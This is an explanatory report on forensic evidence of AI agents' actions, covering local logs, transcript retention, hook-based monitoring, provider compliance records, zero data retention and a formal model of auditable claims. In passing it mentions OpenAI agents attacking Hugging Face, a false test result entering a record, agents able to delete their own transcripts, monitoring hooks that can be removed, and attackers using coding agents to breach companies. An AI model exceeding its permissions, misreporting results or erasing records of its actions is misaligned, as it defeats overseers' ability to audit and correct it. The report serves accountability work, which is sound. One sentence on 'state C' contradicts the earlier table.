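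| Step | Linux default | macOS default | Windows default | With auditing enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the .env file | Sometimes a new access time | Sometimes a new access time | Often nothing | Time, account, program and file |
| Run a shell command | Usually nothing lasting | Scattered traces at most | Names and recent run times of some programs | Each program, often with its arguments |
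| Edit and delete files | New modification times | The same, plus a list of changed paths | The same, plus a journal of changes | The account and program behind each change |
| Query a local database | Nothing about the query | Nothing about the query | Nothing about the query | The query's text, if the database has its own logging on |
| Start a subprocess | Usually nothing lasting | Scattered traces at most | Name and recent run times, for some programs | The subprocess and the program that started it |

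By default, none of the three systems records which program read the .env file. The macOS list and the Windows journal can show that a file disappeared, but not who deleted it. Both eventually lose their oldest entries.

Auditing takes some work to set up. On Linux, an administrator has to write rules naming the files to watch. On Windows, the administrator has to turn on a policy and then mark each file or folder to audit. A separate Windows setting adds command arguments to the record of program starts. Apple has retired the older audit system in macOS, so companies with Macs generally rely on security software instead.

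Databases also tend to record changes but not reads. By default, MySQL keeps a log of changes for 30 days but does not log ordinary queries. PostgreSQL logs statements that fail, so its log may contain the full text of a misspelt query but not of a successful one. SQLite, which stores a whole database in one file, has no query log.

The subprocess is the hardest step to reconstruct because the agent-side log may also miss it. The transcript shows the command that ran the build script and what the script printed. If the script started a program that read the .env file and printed nothing, neither the transcript nor the default system records would show that read.

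### File timestamps as evidence

Red Hat's *Configuring atime Updates* defines three timestamps for files on Linux. The modification time is when the contents last changed, and the access time is when a program last read them. The status-change time is when the file's inode, which holds its permissions and other properties, last changed.

Each file timestamp holds only one value, so if the agent edits a source file at 14:10 and the developer saves it again at 17:00, the modification time becomes 17:00 and no timestamp records the earlier edit. Programs can also set the modification time to any value. On Linux, doing so updates the status-change time, which ordinary programs can't set directly. A large difference between the two times may therefore indicate backdating, but unpacking an old archive can produce the same difference.

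Access times are even less reliable. Updating them every time a program reads a file requires extra disk writes, and few applications use them. Linux therefore normally uses a setting called relatime. It has been the default since kernel version 2.6.30, according to delphij (2024) in *Implement relative atime ("relatime") mount option*, a feature request for another operating system. Under relatime, reading a file updates its access time only if the existing one is older than the last modification or status change, or more than a day old. Red Hat's *Relatime Drive Access Optimization* confirms the one-day threshold.

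The .env file might go through this sequence:

| When | What happens | Access time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | The developer changes a password in the file | Unchanged, and now older than the modification |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The application reads the file | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The agent reads the file | Still Tuesday 09:00 |
| Wednesday 09:30 | The application reads the file again | Wednesday 09:30 |

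The agent's read never appears. By Wednesday morning, the trace of the application's first read has gone too.

The rule still lets an investigator exclude some reads, provided nobody has tampered with the timestamps. If the access time is earlier than the modification time, no program has read the file since that modification. If the access time is later than both other timestamps, more reads may have followed within 24 hours, but none after that. A disk copied on Tuesday evening would therefore look the same whether or not the agent read the file at 14:00. If the last recorded access had been on Sunday, with no later change to the file, the investigator could rule out that read.

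On some computers, a file's access time doesn't show when it was last read. An administrator can turn off access times, and on Linux a program can read files its user owns without updating them. Windows often doesn't update access times on larger drives. Apple's file system by default updates an access time only if it is earlier than the modification time, so a Mac may show only the first read after each change. Investigators should also copy the disk before opening any files, because their own reads can overwrite the evidence.

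### Shell history and version control

Shells such as bash save the commands a person types. A coding agent normally starts a separate, non-interactive shell for each command, and bash does not save commands run this way. An empty history is therefore not evidence that the agent ran no commands.

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) found a similar limit when it examined programs for running language models on one's own computer. The investigators recovered a history file from one of these programs, Ollama, that held every prompt typed at the command line. It held none of the prompts that another program had sent through Ollama's programming interface, which is closer to how an agent works.

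Version control preserves only what someone commits. Git, the most widely used system, stores the contents of the project's files at each commit, with a name, a date and a message. If the agent changes a file three times before the developer commits it, Git normally keeps only the third version. Git does not record which files the agent reads. Teams usually tell Git to ignore .env files to keep passwords out of the project's history, so Git would not record edits to them.

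A deleted source file is easy to recover if someone had committed it to Git. Otherwise, its contents may be gone, because deleting a file from the command line bypasses the recycle bin and modern solid-state drives soon erase the freed space. An agent that rewrites the project's history doesn't immediately destroy the old version, because Git keeps a local list of each branch's earlier positions. By default, entries last 90 days, or 30 days for commits that the branch no longer includes.

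The name on a commit is weak evidence of who wrote the code. Git takes it from the settings on the machine, so an agent's commit normally carries the developer's name unless the harness adds its own. In *Agent ATO*, Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026) describe agents' behaviour as difficult to understand from the final code changes alone. Their tool reconstructs the order in which an agent searched, read, edited and ran tests, but it takes that order from the agent's console logs.

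### The agent's own transcripts

The transcript is therefore usually the best record of a local session. The main coding agents save one by default in a hidden folder in the user's home directory:

| Agent | Location | Default deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | .claude/projects | After 30 days |
| OpenAI Codex | .codex | No age limit documented; optional size limit |
| Gemini CLI | .gemini/tmp | After 30 days |

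These details come from the vendors' documentation, including OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* and Google's *Session management*. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) lists more locations as of July 2026, including .cursor/chats for the coding tool Cursor.

Anthropic's documentation confirms that Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Users can change this period, but the minimum is one day. Willison (2025), a software developer with 379 MB of transcripts, called the default "nasty" and showed how to postpone deletion by 274 years. Many users seem unaware of the default. dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing* describes several complaints about missing transcripts.

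Claude Code deletes old transcripts when it starts, dev.ua explains. They can therefore survive on a laptop where nobody has opened the program since the incident, and an investigator who opens it could delete them. Recent versions keep sessions that someone started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop app, whatever their age, unless the company has set a limit. Claude Code also pauses deletion if it can't safely determine the retention period, for example because a settings file is unreadable.

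Software updates can change which records stay on the computer. Google first offered automatic deletion of conversations in Gemini CLI as an option, then turned it on by default. In March 2026, a contributor's change extended deletion to the whole session folder, so the agent's plans and task lists are now deleted along with the conversation (jerop, 2026).

As long as a Claude Code transcript exists, it is very good evidence of what the agent read. It stores everything that passes through a tool as plain text, including file contents and command output. If the agent read the .env file, the transcript would contain the passwords from that file, and a thief could find them in either place.

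File permissions are the transcript's only protection. The developer can edit or delete it, as can any program running under the developer's account, including the agent. Claude Code and Codex both have settings that stop them from saving a history. Claude Code also has a purge command that deletes a project's transcripts and the matching entries in the prompt history. Some shell snapshots, configuration backups and temporary files remain, so an investigator may still find signs of a session whose transcript was deleted. OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, only renames a deleted transcript, so it is easy to recover.

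A company can copy records off the laptop to protect them from later changes. For example, Codex can export its activity to a central system, but this is off by default.

### Collecting Cursor's activity through hooks

Elastic, which makes search and security software, gave hundreds of its developers the coding agent Cursor and then realised that it had no central record of what the agents did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company built such a record with hooks, points at which Cursor runs a program chosen by the user or company. Elastic's program writes a log entry each time, and other software sends the entries to a central database.

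The program collects 13 types of event:

- the start and end of a conversation
- the moments before and after a shell command
- the moments before and after a call to an outside tool through the Model Context Protocol
- the success or failure of any tool call
- a file edit, after it happens
- a file read, before it happens
- the start and end of a sub-agent, and the end of the agent's main loop

In about two months, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines, or around 200 per machine per day. File reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one. The SWE-chat figures only weakly supported the claim that coding agents mostly read, and this ratio strengthens it. However, the data come from one company, and some shell commands also read files.

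Cursor has only one event for reads, beforeReadFile, which should capture the agent opening a .env file with its built-in reading tool. If the agent instead printed the file with a shell command, the log would show the text of that command under a different event. If it ran a script that opened the file, the log would show only the command that started the script. An investigator who searched only for read events would miss both reads.

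Elastic's log can also lose events without anyone noticing. By default, Cursor goes ahead with an action even if the hook fails, and Elastic's program approves each action before trying to record it. Two faults prevented logging during the roll-out. Cursor could not run the program from a folder with a space in its name, and it ignored the new hooks until someone restarted it. Elastic's Linux machines receive their hooks through the company's Cursor account, so nothing is logged when a developer signs in with a personal account.

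A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks and, on a Mac, edit the local log before it reaches the database. Elastic looks for machines that are active but have stopped sending events. This would reveal a developer who removed the hooks completely, but probably not one who deleted a single log entry.

The hook log is still an agent-side log, even though Elastic stores it centrally, because Cursor controls when the hook runs and what gets reported. To protect its developers' privacy, Elastic does not collect prompts, model replies or file contents, so the local transcript is the better source for why an agent opened a file. The central log is more likely to survive, because the program deletes its local log files after 30 days while the database keeps a copy.

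### OALABS: an intrusion rebuilt from session logs

In June 2026, the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a report on an attacker who had taken over someone else's server and installed coding agents there. The server's owner downloaded the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine, and OALABS recovered more than 1,000 Claude and Codex sessions from that folder. The sessions included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, and the models' written reasoning and refusals.

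The evidence survived because the attacker did not control the server. If the attacker had rented the machine, the logs would probably have stayed inaccessible or been lost with it.

OALABS first had to separate the logs by user, because the attacker had copied Claude from a developer's machine along with the developer's old sessions. By putting the sessions in order, OALABS dated the compromise of the machine to 2 February 2026 and the copying of Claude to 16 February. File timestamps showed that some of the developer's projects had been active months earlier. Claude Code deletes sessions after 30 days by default, so either someone had changed the setting or the deletion had not run.

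OALABS found evidence in the sessions and other files that the attacker had breached at least 14 companies. Much of this evidence is the agents' own account, and confirming exactly what left the companies' systems would require the companies' logs. The sessions also cover only what the attacker did with the agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that nothing in them confirmed whether the attacker made money from the stolen data.

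Other investigators have recovered less. Hyrax (2026) relays a case from Unit 42, a security research team, in which an attacker had set up four AI coding tools. Claude Code's history held only ten entries, mostly connection tests and similar checks, and the team recovered no Codex chats. OpenAI did have a record of its safeguards refusing requests from an account believed to belong to the same campaign. Collections of recovered logs, such as the one Cisco Talos described in August 2026, overrepresent attackers careless enough to leave logs behind.

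### Nx: a search that left its results on GitHub

Nx is a widely used tool for building software. On 26 August 2025, attackers published versions of it that searched developers' computers for passwords and keys. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that these versions were available for just over five hours. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* reports that if a computer had the command-line tools for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, the malicious code used them to help find files.

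The best surviving evidence was on the code-hosting service GitHub, where the malicious code created a public repository in each victim's own account and uploaded a file of results. Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) counted at least 1,400 people with such a repository. GitHub disabled the repositories at 09:00 UTC on 27 August, after about eight hours, according to *NPM Ecosystem Suffers Two AI-Enabled Credential Stealing Supply Chain Attacks*.

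A victim can use a results file to decide which credentials to replace first, but the code or the AI tools may have read other files that it doesn't list. If the upload failed, there would be no results file on GitHub, so the number of repositories is a minimum for the number of computers searched.

The rest of the evidence was on the victims' machines. The malicious code had added a shutdown command to the shell start-up files, where it would remain until someone removed it. The reads themselves would have left at most an updated access time on each file, and relatime would have prevented that update for any unchanged file that another program had opened in the previous day. If Claude Code saved a transcript of its search, the transcript would have been due for deletion by default from about 25 September. A developer who learned of the attack in October could have found the altered start-up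 files but not the list of files that Claude had examined.

### What endpoint monitoring adds

Companies often install endpoint monitoring, security software that logs activity on each computer and sends the logs to a central system. These products commonly record network connections, many file changes, and program starts, including the command and the parent process (the program that launched it). They usually do not record every file read, because a single software build can open tens of thousands of files. Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool for Windows, has no event for an ordinary file read.

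In the fictional session, such a product would probably record the test command, the subprocess and the edited and deleted files. It might record a connection to the local database, but not the query. It would not record the agent opening the .env file with a built-in tool, because the harness opens the file without starting a new program. If the agent used a shell command instead, the recorded command might include the file's name.

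Endpoint monitoring is most useful when someone destroys the local logs. Huntress's *Codex Red* describes a Linux computer that several attackers had compromised while its owner was using Codex. On 6 April 2026, an attacker cleared the shell history and deleted more than 40 log files. Huntress's software had recorded each deletion and sent the record off the machine, so its analysts could reconstruct much of what happened. But the owner had installed the software only on 20 March, after the first compromise, so it had no records from before that date.

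Even a complete list of commands may not show whether the developer or the agent ran them. Elastic notes that the agent's commands appear in monitoring software under the developer's account, inside programs the developer launched. The parent process can help identify the source of a command. In August 2026, Elastic described alerts that traced suspicious activity to a coding agent, although analysts still struggled to tell harmful activity from legitimate work. The parent process is less useful in an editor such as Cursor, where commands from the agent and from the developer's own terminal may descend from the same program.

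Huntress's analysts faced the same problem, because the commands Codex ran to investigate the infection looked like an attacker exploring the machine. They had to match the Codex session logs to the monitoring data by time to tell Codex's commands from an attacker's.

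## Services that keep no record: Claude Cowork's first months and zero data retention

Once a laptop's transcripts are gone, the model provider may have the only remaining copy of what the agent requested and received. Whether an investigator can get that copy depends on the product, the contract and sometimes the date. At the start of 2026, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, had no central record that customers could retrieve, but by the end of August it had a detailed one.

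### Cowork before August 2026

Anthropic's *Release notes* date the first preview of Cowork to 12 January 2026, for individual subscribers with Macs. By March, business customers had it too, and it was on by default. The March version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that three sources administrators would normally check did not cover Cowork:

- audit logs, which list events such as sign-ins
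- data exports, which are bulk copies of conversations
- the Compliance API, through which a company's own software can retrieve records of how its staff use Claude

Cowork kept its history on each user's computer, where administrators could not export it centrally. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Syracuse University kept Cowork off for everyone, and its document *Claude Cowork* describes the missing logs as the most critical concern.

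Anthropic probably held more data than its customers could retrieve. In June, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* stated that Cowork on Enterprise plans already used standard retention, which suggests that Anthropic's servers kept prompts and replies for a time.

The gap outlasted the preview. *Release notes* and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
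|---|---|
| 9 April | General release of Cowork on macOS and Windows |
| 7 July | Cowork starts to become available on the web and phones, with sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud |
| 3 August | The Compliance API returns cloud sessions, in beta |
| 11 August | The Compliance API returns Cowork and Claude Code sessions from users' machines, in beta |
| 26 August | Both leave beta |

An Enterprise customer that adopted Cowork on the day of its general release therefore went four months without central transcripts of its local sessions.

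### Telemetry that administrators had to set up

During those months, administrators could have Cowork send telemetry, a stream of events, to their company's monitoring system in the common OpenTelemetry format. In April, Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced that the events would cover tool calls, files read or modified, and whether a person had approved each action. But "no data flows by default", according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. An administrator must first enter the address of a system to receive the events.

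A company that has set up telemetry may still be unable to tell which file an agent read. Current versions of Cowork leave prompts, replies and tool inputs, including file paths, out of the telemetry unless the administrator turns on content capture. If the account manager in the fictional case had used the default settings, the telemetry would record that Cowork used a tool, when it did so, and which folders were connected, but not the name of the contract. Some older versions sent the content by default, so an investigator has to find out which version was on the laptop.

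Cowork writes these events, so they are an agent-side log. Their advantage over the local history is that they leave the machine, but Anthropic says they do not replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

### What a session record contains

For sessions on users' machines, the Compliance API works without any extra software on the laptop. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that Anthropic builds the record on its own servers from the requests that the app sends to the model. Each record contains:

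- the user's ID, the product, and the times of the first and last requests that Anthropic still holds
- the user's prompts and Claude's replies
- each tool call and its input
- the text of each result, including text from files that Claude read

It leaves out Claude's reasoning, and reasoning was the METR and Redwood researchers' best evidence of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It also replaces images and PDFs with placeholders.

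By default, the API cuts each tool input and each piece of result text to 10,000 bytes. If the contract were 200 KB of plain text, a reviewer would see only the first 5%. The reviewer can raise the limit to about 1 MiB, which would return the whole text if Claude had read it all at once.

Anthropic cautions that these transcripts cover Claude's instructions and output, "not what occurred on the device". Like the local transcript, they would not show that a script had opened a password file if the script printed nothing. A false test result would also enter the record uncorrected, as it did in the experiment by Dai and colleagues.

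Anthropic checks one part of what the app sends. Each new request includes earlier messages, and Anthropic compares the replies attributed to Claude with the ones it captured, marking any it cannot match as unverified. This could expose an app that had invented a reply, but not one that had misreported a command's output.

Anthropic stores local session records for six years by default, while its audit-log export covers 180 days. A company can set its own retention period, but organisations that have configured Claude for US health-privacy rules get at most 30 days. Each request in a session expires separately, so the session's recorded start time becomes later as the oldest requests expire. An investigator who relied on that time could conclude that a long session began later than it did.

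Deleting the history on the laptop does not delete Anthropic's copy. Cloud sessions are less secure in this respect because they have no default retention period, and the Compliance API can't recover a session after someone deletes it.

### What the Compliance API still excludes

The Compliance API captures Cowork sessions only if the customer has enabled it, and it does not cover sessions that ended before then. An organisation that enabled it in September cannot use it to find out what Cowork did in May.

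According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, the API is available only to Enterprise customers and customers of the Claude Platform, where developers build their own software on Claude. Platform customers can use it to retrieve administrative events but not prompts or replies. A small firm on a Team plan can't use it, so it still depends on telemetry and the laptop for records.

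Several kinds of Claude Code session also remain outside, even at an Enterprise customer:

- sessions that use a key from Anthropic's developer console
- sessions that reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
- sessions that run in the cloud instead of on the user's machine
- sessions under zero data retention

*Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Harmonic Security, reported in September that the export from Anthropic's older audit log still contained no Cowork events.

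An investigator who asks for a particular local session and gets a "not found" error can't tell why. The API returns the same error if the session never existed, belongs to an organisation that the investigator's key cannot read, has expired, or ran under zero data retention.

Other vendors differ in what they record and export. Microsoft's Copilot record lists the files used but omits the conversation text. OpenAI offers its enterprise customers a Compliance Logs Platform, which can send logs to security monitoring and data-loss prevention tools. Exports from its coding agent, Codex, are off by default, like Cowork's telemetry.

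### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a model provider processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic offers this to business customers that arrange it through its sales team, one organisation at a time. The main arrangement covers the API for its models, and Claude Code when it uses a business customer's API key. Cowork and Claude's ordinary chat apps are not eligible.

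Anthropic offers a separate zero data retention arrangement for Claude Code to the Enterprise accounts it approves. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, no company arrangement, including this one, covers a developer who signs in with a personal account. Anthropic may therefore hold transcripts of that developer's work that the employer believed nobody had stored.

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no copy that an investigator could ask it to preserve, however quickly they act. The customer's own logs are then the only full record of what the model received and returned.

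In practice, the provider keeps more than the name suggests:

| Data | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|
| Sessions that its safety systems flag | Possibly the full text, for up to two years |
| Results from its safety classifiers | The result, but not the text behind it |
| Code that runs in Anthropic's containers | Container data, for up to 30 days |
| Requests submitted in batches | Up to 29 days |
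| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they reach a set expiry date |

Anthropic states separately that it keeps the classifier results to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI similarly warns that some features may still store data needed to run an application, even when a customer has zero data retention.

The exception for flagged sessions could help an investigator if an agent was visibly attacking a system, because that session might have been flagged. It probably would not help if the agent had quietly opened the wrong customer's contract, since that session is unlikely to have been flagged.

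Token usage also survives in billing records, because Anthropic charges by the token, a unit of text that averages about four characters in English. A 200 KB contract would come to about 50,000 tokens. If the firm's usage for the day was 20,000 input tokens, the agent cannot have sent the whole contract to the model, although it could have sent an extract or copied the file with a command. A total of two million tokens would not show whether the agent had sent the contract.

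### Why the newest models are an exception

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos lines, even for customers with zero data retention. Its reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A system that checks each request and then discards it would miss the pattern.

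OpenAI took another route. In August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across interactions while keeping the promise not to retain content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers have to provide storage that they control.

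Anthropic has since described, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a service that can keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the data and send any warnings to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce the service in phases from autumn 2026 and, in the meantime, gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1.

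A log like this would be better than no log for a company investigating its own agent. It would help a counterparty less because the agent's operator would hold the storage and the keys, so the log wouldn't be an independent record of the operator's conduct, as the provider's copy had been.

### The 2025 preservation order

The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over the use of their articles to train language models, and they wanted OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside, from then on, all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or privacy law might require it.

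Three days later, the judge refused to reconsider the order. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists those affected as users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention. On 27 May, the court clarified that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. According to the law firm Duane Morris's *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the court approved a negotiated change in October that ended the continuing duty but required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside. OpenAI describes this data as limited user data from April to September.

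The April date suggests how far back such an order can preserve data. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, so on 13 May it could still have had chats that users deleted in the second half of April, but a chat deleted in March should already have been gone. The order stopped pending deletions but could not restore chats that had already been erased.

An order to stop deleting data could not preserve zero-retention traffic. OpenAI told its business customers, "Because it is not stored, this court order doesn’t affect that data". Even if a court had made OpenAI start recording this traffic, the record would have covered only what customers sent afterwards.

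An injured party who wants a model provider's records of an agent has to find out early which data retention arrangement the operator had. With OpenAI's standard API, a demand to preserve the logs has to take effect within about 30 days of the action. If the operator had zero data retention, the party would do better to use that time to pursue the operator's own logs and records from the systems the agent touched.

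### The case for keeping no log

The preservation order also shows why customers ask for zero data retention. It required OpenAI to keep conversations that people with no part in the lawsuit had chosen to delete. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), an objection filed on 3 June, OpenAI argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified so broad a demand. OpenAI was defending its own interests, but a company that keeps data for one purpose can still be forced later to keep it, or hand it over, for another.

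This concern is stronger for agents because their transcripts contain whatever they read. Anthropic warns that the Compliance API does not redact passwords or personal data from the text it returns. An agent that opens 50 customer files can create a second copy of much of their contents outside the system built to protect them, and with six-year retention, that copy may last longer than the originals.

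Businesses also have legal reasons for wanting zero data retention. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, many in regulated industries, and reports that strict rules often govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. If a model provider stores that material, the company has to treat the provider as another data vendor, notify its customers and change its contracts.

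These are good reasons for the provider not to keep a copy, but weaker reasons for having no record anywhere, since the customer can log its agents' actions in a system that already meets the customer's own rules. Investigators lose the most when a customer arranges zero data retention and keeps no record itself.

### Sandboxes that disappear after a run

Some agents work in a temporary sandbox, which the operator or provider destroys when the task ends. According to Harmonic Security, each Cowork session in the cloud runs this way. Files and command history that exist only in the sandbox disappear with it.

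In Cowork's case, the nearest surviving evidence is what crossed the sandbox's boundary, including the session transcript and requests to connected services such as a mail system. Anthropic makes those requests from outside the sandbox, and the connected service can log them. A separate proxy controls the sandbox's other network traffic and could record its destinations.

A company that runs its own sandboxes on a cloud service will usually have a bill showing how long they ran. It may also have a record of which credential started them, such as CloudTrail's Event history for virtual machines on AWS. Neither record shows what happened inside the sandboxes.

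Hugging Face's investigators could recover logs from the Modal sandbox because it still existed. If its owner had deleted it after each run, they would have had only Hugging Face's own logs and whatever Modal had kept.

Local Cowork sessions also run code in an isolated virtual machine, but on the user's computer. Security software on that computer may detect little of what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a beta feature that lets administrators run their monitoring software inside the virtual machine. The feature does not cover cloud sessions.

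### Models on the user's own hardware

An agent that uses a model on the company's own machines sends nothing to a model provider, so no provider keeps a copy of the session, flags it or bills for tokens. This can be a reason to run a model locally, as it was for Hugging Face when it analysed logs that contained stolen credentials.

In one Claude Desktop mode, which comes close to this arrangement, the customer chooses who runs the model and conversations stay on the device. According to Anthropic's *Data storage*, the app writes an audit file for each Cowork session in this mode, with the full prompts, replies, tool inputs and results. The app never sends the file anywhere and deletes it along with the session.

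The audit file can include a chain of digital signatures linking each entry to the one before, but the signatures give limited protection. The signing key is stored in a file beside the log, so a person or program that can read the key and edit the log could presumably sign a false version. The app does not check the signatures, and checking them would not show whether entries are missing from the end, which matters because an agent's last actions are often the ones in dispute.

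If that file is gone, an investigator has to look for records of the agent's contacts with other systems. The company's network equipment may show which outside addresses the machine reached, and its sign-in service may show which accounts it used. If the company had set up telemetry in this mode, each event would also include the user's identity and computer login. An agent that only read local files would leave no network or sign-in records.

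### Small tool servers

Agents often get information from small outside services, like the currency converter in the fictional case. Many of these services connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a single developer can run an MCP server without being required to log requests. Harmonic Security quotes Anthropic as saying it "doesn't security-audit or manage any MCP server".

Zero data retention at the model provider does not apply to these services. The currency service could keep the customer's name and price for years even if Anthropic stored nothing, or it could discard the request immediately.

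The best remaining evidence is usually the agent-side log. Cowork and Claude Code give each call to one of these servers a name that identifies the server and the tool, and their transcripts include the call's input. Without a transcript, a firewall entry may show that the laptop contacted the server. If the service charges for each request, its invoice shows the number of requests that month.

Identity records help if the agent signed in to the tool server through the company's own sign-in service, which can log the account and the time. Many small services instead issue a key once and accept it indefinitely. The company might then have a record of the day someone set up the connection, but not of the agent's later requests.

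## What a missing record allows an investigator to conclude

Investigators often find no record of an action they suspect. The agent may not have acted, or it may have acted without anyone recording it. Zhao and colleagues offer a method for deciding when a missing record is enough to tell which happened. They explain it with the constructed email case introduced earlier, in which a firm claims "a person approves every external email" sent by its AI agent.

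### Making the claim checkable

Nobody can check the firm's claim as worded, because it doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval, or which records would show it. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if it fixes four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
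- the rule for reaching a verdict

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. This policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends the email. A grant is a permission, issued by the firm's authorization server, that names the recipient and the attachment's hash (its digital fingerprint). The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

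Three systems hold the relevant records. The agent keeps its own log. Other teams run the authorization server, which logs grants, and the mail gateway, which logs deliveries and calculates the hash of each attachment.

The claim that the emails complied with the policy is contradicted if the records establish that at least one email broke the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, establishing it requires a grant log that is complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if the auditor can show that the records captured every email the claim covers and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

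### The five states of evidence

| State | Evidence | Finding for the email | March claim, on this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | No email examined | Undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree, and a person approved the grant before delivery | Complied | Undecidable until the auditor has checked every other email |
| C | A confirmation in the agent's chat window, a delivery, and no grant in a complete grant log | Violated P-7 | Contradicted |
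| D | No grant in the agent's entry, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| E | Three emails in a signed agent log, four at the gateway | Undecidable for the fourth | Undecidable |

In state A, the configuration shows what the agent could do in March, but not what it did. In state B, the logs are strong evidence about one email, because the server recorded a person's approval four seconds before the gateway recorded the delivery, and the recipient and hash match in all three logs.

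In state C, someone apparently clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window and may well have wanted the email sent. But P-7 requires a grant, and the server never issued one. From the verdict, an investigator can conclude that the email broke the policy, but can't tell what the person intended.

No grant appears in the records for state C or state D. In C, the log that should contain the grant is complete, so the grant never existed. In D, the server may have recorded a grant during the hour now missing from the log, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the missing hour as a separate failure.

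Zhao and colleagues made up these records for teaching and have not tested the method on a real firm. The case shows how the reasoning works, but not how often auditors would reach each verdict.

### Why some claims can never be supported

The same paper proves limits on what any auditor can conclude, using a model with these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its own records, but never records an action it did not take.
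- An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records what passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

A "world" is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

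**Lemma 1.** If a sound rule has the same records as input in two worlds, and the claim is true in only one of them, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

*Proof.* The records are the same in both worlds, so the rule returns the same verdict in both. Because the claim is true in one world and false in the other, "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of them, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

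**Coverage corollary.** A sound rule can never return "supported" if, in every world, a violating action could be added without changing any independent record that the rule reads.

*Proof.* If the claim is false, "supported" would be wrong. If it is true, it would be false in a second world that differs only by one extra action, which violates the policy and which the audited party leaves out of its log. The audited party's log and, by assumption, the independent records are the same in both worlds, so by Lemma 1 the rule must return "undecidable".

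In the fictional case of the renewal offer, the firm might claim that its agent opened only the customer file it needed. Under Amazon S3's default settings, opening another file would leave no independent record. An entry in the agent's transcript showing that the agent opened a second file could contradict the claim. But the absence of such an entry could support the claim only if the investigator trusted the transcript to be complete.

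A similar proof applies to approvals. If only the agent's own software recorded them, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved anything. Even an independent log can't establish that a person approved an email's recipient if it records only that they approved the email.

### Why one exception is enough

Contradicting the March claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an email covered by the claim appears in the records, and no grant for it appears in a complete grant log, the claim is false in every world that fits those records. The email must have been sent, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing. There was no grant, because the complete log would have included it.

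State C therefore makes the March claim undecidable, whatever the other records contain. If the agent sent 400 emails that month and an auditor matched 399 to valid grants but could not resolve the last, the auditor would still have to return "undecidable".

One reliable log entry can refute a claim about every email, but supporting the claim requires a complete log. The reverse is true of a claim that something happened at least once. A single reliable entry can support the claim that someone opened the contract file, while refuting it requires a log that would have recorded every read. Someone investigating a leak can therefore often confirm that a file was opened, but can much less often rule it out.

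### What a signed log leaves open

A digital signature shows who supplied a log and that nobody has changed the signed entries since. A hash chain also reveals edits to old entries, but the audited party could rebuild and re-sign the whole chain undetected unless an outside organisation holds a checkpoint, which is a copy of the chain's latest hash at a known time.

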